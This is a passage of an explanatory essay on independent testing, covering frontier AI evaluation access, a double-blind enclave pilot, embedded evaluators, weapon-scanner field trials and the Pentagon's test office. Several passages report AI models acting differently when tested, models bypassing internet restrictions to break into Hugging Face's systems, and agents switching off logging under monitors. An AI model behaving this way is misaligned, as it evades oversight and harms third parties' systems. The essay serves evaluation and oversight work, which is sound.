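MLCommons acknowledges that a good result means only that the test has not identified critical weaknesses. It also acknowledges that experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, whereas real users' prompts are often neither. Laboratory tests of baggage screening likewise differ from real use.

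### Queries, internals, staff and records

How much an outsider can learn about a frontier model depends on the access the developer gives. It helps to separate three levels, although actual agreements often mix them:

| Access | What a tester can examine | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Answers, refusals, skill at dangerous tasks, resistance to disguised requests | Why the model answered as it did, and how the company uses it internally |
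| Model internals | Activity inside the network, exact probabilities, effects of altering the model | Whether the company's monitoring works and whether staff act on alarms |
| Staff and records | Training history, internal tests, monitoring, incident reports, employees' concerns | Whatever the developer withholds or never wrote down |

Testers can do a lot of useful work with query access alone. They can send 10,000 requests for help with poisons, some disguised as chemistry homework, and count how many get past the safeguards. If the developer also supplies a version without safeguards, testers can find out whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or merely refuses to use it.

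Rare failures are much harder to find with query access alone. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. A tester with query access would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, but a tester who can read the exact probabilities the model assigns to each word can calculate the chance of that answer from a single run. Access to internals also lets testers look for patterns in the network's activity that go with deception, for example, and change them to see whether the behaviour changes.

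Access to a model's internals matters more if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model capable of both deception and spotting tests could appear harmless in an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. An inspector can learn a good deal about a weapon scanner by carrying knives through it, because the scanner can't recognise a test or deceive the inspector. Good answers to queries are weaker evidence about a frontier model, and the group argues that outside evaluators need access to its internals.

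Some risks come from a company's practices as much as from its model. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. To judge whether it could happen again, an outsider would have to know what the company's monitors cover and who responds to their alarms.

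Developers may reasonably worry about letting outsiders see so much. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators could come across trade secrets by accident. They suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and temporarily restricting which companies they can work for afterwards. They also note that inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat-packing plants. AI companies may have more valuable secrets than meat packers, but the difference between their secrets and a bank's is probably not large enough to make inspection impossible.

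### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Even query access creates a secrecy problem, because a tester who sends prompts through a developer's usual service reveals them to the developer. The developer may promise not to record the prompts, but the tester has to trust it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators it is difficult to trust their independence or their results. The alternative is to give the tester the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but most developers will not take that risk.

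In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model in which Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The tests relied on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory. The chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a digital fingerprint of the enclave's software, so that people elsewhere can check what is running before they send anything.

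Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the code that analyzes the answers.
2. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computer and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks for the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
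4. If necessary, the parties exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each party uploads its secret material and its code, and may black out the sensitive parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
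7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties chose.

The first of two evaluators was AVERI, a research institute headed by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. It used AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either. OpenMined, which makes the software that managed the exchange, had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's institute. That trial used an old public model and five rows of public data, so neither side risked exposing confidential information.

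The pilot did not fully achieve step 6. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that the project could not replace, so AVERI could not inspect or check all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Outsiders could not reproduce every part of the enclave's operating system.

These gaps are serious because Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from whom the prompts were supposed to be secret. The enclave's guarantee assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not collude against the user. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, and the arrangement still makes an accidental leak much less likely than sending them through the usual service. But a sceptic would find a second pilot more convincing if it ran on a rival's cloud and somebody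 other than Google verified the enclave.

Enclaves can have ordinary security flaws too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of another enclave system, which Meta built to process private messages. The auditors found several flaws that undermined its privacy, and Meta fixed them before launch.

The technical paper gives no scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety. The method looks practical, since Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5% and say the main burden is now legal agreements and code review. It could make query testing much more trustworthy, but evaluators cannot learn what the developer's staff know from a double-blind test of the model's answers.

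### Embedded evaluators and the terms of their access

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and soon afterwards OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

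On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. They welcomed the commitments and set out five conditions for making such evaluations credible:

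- Evaluators should be independent of the company, disclose conflicts of interest and control what they write. No payment should depend on what they find.
- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
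- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or through loss of funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff, except where customers' data needs protection.

The letter calls embedded evaluation a complement to wider public transparency and access for other researchers. The Forum also has a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1.

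Four days later, OpenAI published what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for them to cover and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this delay for software flaws, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay is less obviously justified for other findings, such as that the company ignored its own alarms.

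In November came the first agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives enough detail about a six-week pilot, due to start in early December, to compare it with the letter:

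| What the letter asks for | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Editorial control and no payment tied to findings | Editorial control and no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction only for a limited time and for specific reasons | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
| Public release of findings | No publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
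| Unfiltered communication with the board | Direct access to a board safety committee, which gets the unredacted report |
| Access equal to highly privileged employees | Selected models, tests and documents, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |

Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and the two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling of these terms, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. The public would not learn of a similar danger from Transluce's report, although the board committee would.

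Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations in the pilot seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, though the pilot still lets outsiders examine much more than the finished model.

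Fuller access would not be enough on its own. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, makes this objection. An evaluator could spend months in an AI company's offices, read thousands of documents and still have no idea whether its safeguards work. METR and Redwood Research had some of this trouble when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

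One remedy is to test a claim that could prove false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Suppose a company says its monitors catch 95% of attempts by its AI agents to switch off logging. An embedded evaluator could stage 200 such attempts and count the alarms. If the claim were true, about 190 attempts would set off an alarm, and 170 would be far too few to explain by chance. The evaluator needs access to run this test, but the number of alarms is the evidence.

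Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, so that evaluators can see whether the company has fixed the problems they found. Continuous assessment also answers much of the complaint that outside testers are too slow, because embedded evaluators can start work on a new model while the developer is still training it. However, it would require many skilled people, and few organisations have them.

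### Who controls the means of testing

Evaluators who write the questions for a test may still depend on someone else to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines four aspects of this dependence. *Power* covers who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computers, data, money and models the test needs. *Access* covers how long and on what terms evaluators can use those resources. *Adequacy* is whether the test is rigorous and suits the setting it is meant to describe. *Independence* is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish their findings and continue their work without anyone's approval.

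The study applied these questions to twelve African evaluation projects from late 2022 to 2025. In some, Africans supplied data or labour for tests that others had designed. For example, hospitals in five African countries contributed ultrasound scans to a study led from Barcelona but had no part in its design or analysis. The Barcelona study needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so the cost of hardware did not keep them out.

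In other projects, African teams designed the tests but ran them on resources they did not control. IrokoBench, a set of language tests, relied on five separate short-term sources of computing. Only two projects, one in Uganda and one in South Africa, controlled both the design and the resources, and they were the only ones to reach a high degree of independence. Teams that controlled only the design reached partial independence at most. The study notes that this is partly a matter of definition, since it counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. It also notes that twelve cases show a pattern, not a statistical result.

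To test whether a shortage of resources in Africa alone explained the pattern, the study also looked at three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, most of them from rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but according to the records, the lead institute ran them and scored the answers with its own tools. Canada is much richer, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises either. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role or had agreed to specialise.

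Automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had the Kiswahili speakers best placed to notice bad scores in that language, but it did not control the scoring tools. The study recommends that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work, including choosing how to score it.

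## The case for testing by the operator

Supporters of operator testing argue that whether a system works depends largely on conditions that differ from one building to the next. A laboratory removes these differences so that it can compare scanners fairly. A detector's performance depends on the entrance where it stands, the people who pass and what they carry, the threshold, the staff, and what happens after an alarm, and only the operator has all of these in one place.

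Suppose a scanner sounds an alarm for 95% of pistols. At one school, the guards search the right bag after 90% of those alarms and find the pistol in 90% of those searches, so the school finds 77% of pistols (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). At a second school with the same scanner, the guards search the right bag just as often, but they are hurried and find the pistol in only 60% of those searches, so the school finds 51%. A laboratory that tested only the scanner would report 95% for both schools.

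Holden and colleagues similarly see no single right way for airports to buy or use AI, because airports differ so much in size and traffic. One medium-sized airport in their guidebook installed video software to spot intruders at the perimeter and tell people from animals. The software needed extensive further training to deal with false alarms. A developer can't easily prepare for these false alarms, because the animals, the fence and the light are different at every airport.

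The operator also faces more direct consequences than the developer when a system misses a threat. If a scanner lets a pistol into a school, pupils and staff are in danger, while the developer may lose a customer. Operators may also have a legal duty to check their systems. In the Bridges case, an English court faulted a police force for not checking for itself whether its face recognition software was biased.

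Even companies that sell security software sometimes argue for testing by the operator. *Secure.com warns AI security tools can falter in production* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers guidance in which one vendor warns network security teams that AI tools may be 45% to 50% less accurate in live use than in the laboratory. That figure is the vendor's own and probably shouldn't carry much weight, but the guidance describes several useful methods.

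### Criteria, pilots and shadow mode

The work starts before the equipment arrives, with written acceptance criteria. These are the results a system has to achieve before the operator relies on it, and preferably before the operator pays for it. A school with 1,200 pupils might write down four:

- The scanner and the guards together find at least 58 of 60 hidden test weapons, 20 of which are knives.
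- No more than 6% of pupils without weapons set off the alarm.
- Every pupil is inside within 40 minutes of the gates opening.
- The developer tells the school about every software update, and the school may repeat the tests afterwards.

Numerical thresholds chosen in advance are harder to dispute than a criterion such as "performs satisfactorily", which is of little use because almost any result can meet it once the district has announced the purchase.

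The operator then runs a pilot, using the system at one entrance for a few weeks with the real crowd. A pilot measures false alarms, queues and workload well. In 20 school days, 1,200 pupils make 24,000 trips through the scanner, and a false alarm rate of 5% would produce about 1,200 alarms. The same pupils bring the same binders every morning, so the pilot estimates the false alarm rate less precisely than 24,000 trips by different people would, but the estimate is still far better than anything a developer could get from a dozen employees.

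A pilot shows much less about detection because few people are likely to bring weapons. New York's pilot of Evolv scanners in the subway, for instance, had many more false alarms than weapons found. Season also matters, since a scanner that does well in June may struggle in January, when people wear coats.

Sometimes an outside laboratory runs the pilot on the operator's premises. Airport Technology reported that a US Department of Homeland Security laboratory tested SeeTrue's baggage-screening software on passengers' bags at a checkpoint in Las Vegas airport, after successful laboratory trials. The software worked alongside the checkpoint's scanners. The article quotes SeeTrue's chief executive but gives no error rates, so it is evidence that laboratories see a need for field trials, but not that the software passed one.

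In shadow mode, the system runs beside existing practice and records its judgements, but nobody acts on them. Secure.com's guidance, as Lagonsin reports it, treats the first weeks after installation as such a probation period. Staff then study the cases where the system and the analysts disagreed. Suppose a network team handles 1,000 alerts in a month and disagrees with the system on 40. A senior analyst could investigate those 40 without knowing which verdict came from the system. Checking a sample of the alerts that both the team and the system dismissed would also be sensible, because both may miss the same threats.

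The guidance advises looking at the tool's reasons as well as its verdicts. A tool that flags a real intrusion only because it happened at 3 a.m. will miss the same intrusion at noon.

Shadow mode suits computer networks better than school gates. If a scanner at a gate detects what looks like a pistol, it would be irresponsible to let the pupil walk on just to avoid disturbing the test. A supervisor therefore has to watch the alarms hidden from the guards and step in for the serious ones, and the guards will soon learn that someone else is watching.

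### Covert trials and the rule of three

In a covert trial, a tester walks in with a dummy pistol in a schoolbag, and the guards don't know it is a test. The trial covers every step from the sensor to the search. Somebody in charge has to know about it, because a guard may call the police, who may arrive armed.

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A scanner's certificate could not have predicted this, because it does not cover the people who use the scanner.

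Few operators will get such a clear answer from 70 trials. More often a system finds everything, and the operator wants to know how much that proves. Suppose that its true miss rate is *p*. The chance that it finds all of *n* independent test weapons is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

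This is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A system that misses one weapon in eight could therefore still get a perfect score in 20 trials. Any misses raise the upper limit on the miss rate. With one miss in 60 trials, the limit is about 8%, and with two it is about 10%.

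If the school demanded 60 out of 60, it would turn away some good systems. A system that misses 2% of weapons in the long run has about a 70% chance of missing at least one in 60. Under the rule of 58 out of 60, the same system would pass nearly nine times in ten, but some worse systems would pass as well. The school would have to run more trials to be both strict with bad systems and fair to good ones.

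The trials also have to be independent, which 60 trials on one morning with one guard are not. Suppose that one guard in ten waves everybody through. Testers who meet only one guard have a 90% chance of meeting an attentive one and recording an excellent score. If they meet 60 different guards, the chance that all are attentive is less than 1 in 500. Spreading the trials over shifts, entrances and months takes little extra effort and makes the result much more informative.

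The trials must also resemble real threats, because the formula applies only to weapons like the ones in the test, carried in the same way. If the school finds all 60 test weapons, the upper limit on its overall miss rate is 5%, but for the 20 knives among them it is 14%. The test sets no upper limit for kinds of weapon that it did not include. The test weapons also need the right physical properties. A plastic pistol would be useless for testing a scanner that responds to metal, and an unusually large steel one would be too easy to detect.

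Attackers make this problem worse because they don't choose weapons at random. Someone who knows that the scanner often misses knives will bring a knife. The school should therefore pay more attention to the scanner's worst result for any one type of weapon than to its average, and it should let its testers try to sneak weapons past the scanner.

### What alarm logs leave out

Covert trials are expensive and awkward, but an operator can't calculate a system's detection rate from its alarm log alone, because the log doesn't record threats that raised no alarm.

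In the earlier example, a venue has 10,000 visitors a day, 2 of them armed, and its scanner detects 90% of weapons. Over 100 days, 200 armed visitors arrive and the log shows about 180 weapons. If 4 visitors a day were armed and the scanner detected only 45% of weapons, 400 armed visitors would arrive and the log would again show about 180. The manager would see the same record of success either way, although about 20 armed visitors would get in undetected in the first case and about 220 in the second.

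Operators can still use logs to measure false alarms if guards search everyone the scanner flags and record what they find. Nearly all visitors are harmless, so the number of false alarms divided by the number of visitors is very close to the false alarm rate.

The venue could test the system by searching a random sample of the people who set off no alarm, but planting test weapons is much cheaper. At a detection rate of 90%, only about 1 in 47,500 of the people sampled would be carrying a weapon, so the guards would have to search about as many visitors as the venue gets in a week to find one or two.

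As a partial alternative, network teams can run a second detector and use its catches to test the first. Suppose detector B finds 30 real intrusions and detector A also finds 24 of them. If the two err independently, that suggests A has a detection rate of 80%. They usually don't, because an attack that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The 80% is then too high, since the sample contains none of the attacks that both missed.

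### Replay, thresholds and drift

Planting threats is easiest on a computer network, where a team can record an attack and run it again safely. The guidance Lagonsin describes recommends replaying known attacks every month to check that the tool still detects them after changes to the network or to users' habits. A team can run 300 replays overnight, whereas 300 covert trials could take a school years. Airports do something similar when they show fake images of weapons on screeners' displays, although this tests the screener, not the scanner.

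Replay tests a detector only against old attacks. A detector that recognises one exact sequence of commands may pass every monthly test yet miss an attacker who changes a single step. Teams can reduce the problem by varying the recordings and adding new ones, but a good replay score mostly shows that the system still works as it did before.

The operator can use results from a pilot and some trials to set the threshold. The number of alarms it can handle depends on its staff. The school's four guards need about two minutes for each search, so in 40 minutes they can search 80 of the 1,200 pupils, or 6.7%. The 6% in the acceptance criteria is based on this figure. If the threshold produces more alarms than the guards can handle, the queue will grow or the searches will get worse. The automated baggage detector that Holden and colleagues describe for screening airport workers has the same constraint,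 because its threshold determines how many items go to a human reviewer.

The school should then repeat the covert trials at the new threshold. A lower threshold may not help if it causes so many extra alarms that the overworked guards find fewer weapons.

Performance can change even if nobody changes the settings, for example when a school moves its entrance, pupils start carrying metal water bottles, or the developer sends out an update. To notice these changes, the operator needs a baseline from the first weeks. Secure.com's guidance lists the false alarm rate, the average time staff take to assess an alert, the share of alerts they close, and how often they override the tool. If any of these changes noticeably within 30 days, the team should find out why.

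The guidance gives most weight to how often analysts override the tool's advice, and treats frequent overrides as the clearest sign that the tool needs adjusting. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because the tool may have improved or the analysts may have started accepting its advice without checking it. The operator can test for this by adding a few wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the analysts reject.

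None of these routine figures will show a fall in the detection rate. The operator has to keep planting threats to measure it, and a small monthly test may not be enough. Suppose that the detection rate falls from 95% to 85%. In a month with 20 trials, the school should expect three misses instead of one, but it would see three or more only about 60% of the time. Even if the rate had stayed at 95%, it would see three or more misses in about one month in thirteen. Combining several months' results is more reliable but takes longer.

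### Outside testers who work for the airport

Airports can get help with this work from the National Safe Skies Alliance, which published the guidebook by Holden and colleagues and runs two testing programmes for airports. ASSIST (Airport Security Systems Integrated Support Testing) evaluates equipment, systems and procedures at airports around the country, and the airports use the results when deciding what to install. POST (Performance and Operational System Testing) tracks the performance of equipment that an airport already owns, throughout the equipment's life.

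An airport can use ASSIST to find out whether a gate alarm works with its doors and staff, and POST to check three years later whether it still does. Both programmes use professional testers at the operator's site, so they avoid the main weaknesses of laboratory tests and amateur trials.

An airport gives up some control in return. A Safe Skies committee sets ASSIST's priorities, so an airport with an urgent question may have to wait. The alliance's guidebook therefore also includes material airports can use on their own, including a five-phase plan for introducing AI and a checklist of security controls for assessing a vendor's product before installation.

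### How the US military tests what it buys

The US military has the most developed form of operator testing. Each service has its own agency that tests new weapons with ordinary troops. A separate Pentagon office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the test plans for major programmes and judges the results. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over inadequately tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

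Within a military service, the programme office, which manages a weapon's development and purchase, wants the weapon to reach production, while the troops want it to work. U.S. law therefore separates testers from buyers within the same organisation. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as field tests under realistic combat conditions to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The director of operational testing is a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The director's office is independent of every official responsible for buying weapons, can see all the records it considers necessary, and can go directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval.

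The office gets its power from Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, which bars a major weapon from going beyond a first, limited production run until operational testing is complete and the director has reported to the Secretary and Congress. In the report, the director judges whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is fit for combat. Congress must get exactly the same text as the Secretary. Computer modelling and reviews of paperwork don't count as operational testing on their own.

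The same section bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. A contractor that helped to develop the weapon may not help to set the criteria for judging it, and the director may not hire advisers who worked on it without a written waiver, which the Pentagon's inspector general reviews. A school district could copy the maintenance exception by letting the vendor's engineer adjust the scanner during the trial only if he will also be at the gate next year.

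The arrangement has gaps. The tests are funded from the budget of the weapon being tested, so the office is less financially independent than its other powers suggest, although the director must approve the level of funding in the test plan. The law also controls full production more tightly than use. If the Pentagon sends a weapon into service early, the law requires only that the director report as soon as practicable.

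The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the extra rules that AI needs. Developers and testers share three sets of data, much like the training, tuning and test data of any machine-learning project. Only the testers have the fourth set. It shares no examples with the others and includes some unlike those in the training data, so that testers can see how the system handles unfamiliar situations.

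Much of the manual is about the people who use the system. Testers examine whether users can predict what it will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time to prevent harm. Each programme must also decide in advance which changes after delivery will trigger new tests, and testers are to support ways of returning to an earlier version if the current one goes wrong. Until testing methods mature, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

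### The 2025 cut to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and contractor support was to end within seven days. The contractors came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that also kept the office's test data. Staff then had no access to the data for about two months.

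A year later, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). According to its figures, the number of posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, but unevenly. The cyber security team had 9 of its previous 10 posts, while the land warfare team had 5 of 19. The testing office oversaw 173 programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 265 in 2024, but that was still nearly four for each civilian post, compared with about two before.

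Hegseth's case for the cut rests on money and speed. He estimated that it would save $300 million a year and, as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports, reduce "bureaucratic overhead". The services have their own test agencies, so a second layer of review may look redundant. A weapon that arrives a year late also leaves troops with the old one for another year. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said that November.

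Some of the evidence supports him. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and that many programmes left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, cancellations and mergers. Military Times points out that GAO identified no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault.

The critics include William LaPlante, formerly the Pentagon's head of acquisition. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, that the military needs an independent view of whether a service has tested properly. "You need to keep people honest," he said. His support for the office carries some weight because its reports could have delayed his own programmes.

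GAO's interviews also support the critics. The office's remaining staff said they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they didn't know, and cited a lack of expertise in electronic warfare. They also worried that the services would use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid testing. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route.

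The lack of a confirmed failure is weak evidence in favour of the cut, for the same reason that an alarm log can't give a detection rate. The office's job was to find hidden faults, and fewer people are now looking for them. The savings are also uncertain. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in a letter that the Pentagon had still given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

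The decision may also have had a less flattering motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported that the office lost most of its staff partly because it planned to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile defence system, as its job required. The sources were anonymous, so this may be wrong.

The military could probably have become faster without such deep cuts. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon bring testers into programmes early, test repeatedly during development, when problems are cheaper to fix, and keep asking users what they think. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five, but according to the Warren and Norcross letter it had carried out none of them by August 2026. On the published evidence, the critics have the better case.

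Congress has pushed back in part. A December 2025 law requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, and lets the director bring in research centres again. The current text, in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, also adds a duty to conduct tests in a way that supports the purchasing system's objectives. A future Secretary might use that phrase against a director whose tests take too long.

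Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to press for speed, especially with AI. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy lists testing among possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive sections 139 and 4171, but it may be able to waive the manual on testing AI, which is an internal rule. As issued in 2024, the manual doesn't cover language models anyway, so the newest and least predictable systems may get the least specific testing.

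The public now sees less of the results. By the end of July 2026, the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any classified report, but it doesn't mention a website. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always meant the public to have the reports.

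### Small samples, scarce skills and restrictive contracts

A school district can run enough trials to catch a disastrous fault in a scanner. If somebody has installed the scanner wrongly, so that it misses half of all weapons, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through ten trials without a miss, and ten trials take only a morning. The most common objection to testing by operators, that one site can't run enough trials, applies mainly when the aim is to prove that a scanner is excellent, since it takes 300 trials without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%.

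Sites can also pool their results. If 20 schools each run 15 trials and nobody records a miss, the 300 trials put the average miss rate across the schools below 1%. They don't show that every school's rate is that low. Fifteen clean trials at one school leave an upper limit of 18%, so the pooled result could easily fail to reveal one school with careless guards among 19 with careful ones.

Lack of skill is a harder problem. Few head teachers know how to design a covert trial, and an airport manager quoted by Holden and colleagues doubted that organisations with badly classified data were ready for AI at all. Staff can do some of the work without special training, such as counting false alarms or timing searches. An operator can hire help for the rest, as airports do through Safe Skies. But the operator should still decide what to test, because a consultant who has never seen the school gate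 at 8:30 may test the wrong thing.

Contracts can also restrict an operator's testing. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results, a practice that goes back to a dispute between Oracle and the database researcher David DeWitt in the 1980s. A vendor might also keep control of the threshold or withhold the scores behind each alarm. An operator has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the Pentagon's manual has testers help write contracts to secure access to training data, models and the developer's methods.

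A small school district can't make the same demands as the Pentagon, but it can ask vendors for the right to run covert trials, share the results with other districts, export its own alarm data and hear about updates in advance. If a vendor refuses all four, the district can weigh that when deciding whether to buy. Vendors would find it harder to refuse districts that buy together.

Even if districts start from a laboratory's results and test only what is different about their own schools, they will repeat some of each other's work. Shared facilities would help. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test centres and a central register of places where the military and its partners can test equipment. Operators of civilian systems could go further and agree on a standard set of dummy weapons and a standard way of recording trials, so that results from different sites can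 be combined.

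## Do developers' results hold up when others test?

When outsiders test a security product, they often report worse figures than the company that sells it. The company may still have been honest and correct, because testers can get different results if they choose different thresholds, test with different weapons or count different things as errors. These explanations all come up in disputes over a weapon scanner, a gunshot detector, the face recognition software that British police use, and an AI model that finds flaws in software.

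### Evolv's stadium test

Evolv's early claims implied that its system would miss very little. Its chief executive at the time, Peter George, said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. When asked at an investor conference in June 2022 whether Evolv would have stopped the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, he answered that the system would find any weapon that went through it. The Uvalde gunman had started firing before he entered the building, according to The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023).

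The best-known outside test of Evolv's Express scanner took place in October 2021 at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, ran the field exercise, in which security practitioners rated the scanner against a list of criteria. NCS4 published a report in March 2022 with an overall score of 2.84 out of 3, and Evolv advertised the result as independent validation.

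A second, 52-page version remained private until the security research company IPVM obtained it through a freedom of information request. That version gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives. According to BBC News, the scanner missed 42% of them in 24 walk-throughs. The scanner did much better on guns and detected many types every time, though 10TV reported that it missed a very small pistol twice.

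The public score looked good because it was an average that counted every item equally. IPVM found that an icon warning of a lost connection counted as much as detecting knives. A scanner that scored 3 on nine minor functions and 0 on knives would still average 2.7.

The main public source on how the report was written is IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, which draws on more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts. Evolv, which had paid for the exercise, drafted the criteria and sent the final version the day before the test. The report then went through at least 14 drafts. Using tracked changes, Evolv's staff deleted the knife score and a sentence saying that the system could not detect every knife. They also changed a warning that umbrellas and similar objects "will" cause false alarms to say that they "may".

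NCS4 replied that it used the tracked changes only to collect feedback, kept control of the document, and did not change any individual ratings. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores. IPVM disputes this because Evolv's marketing chief had asked whether NCS4 could delete a low score for the audible alarm. NCS4 kept that score.

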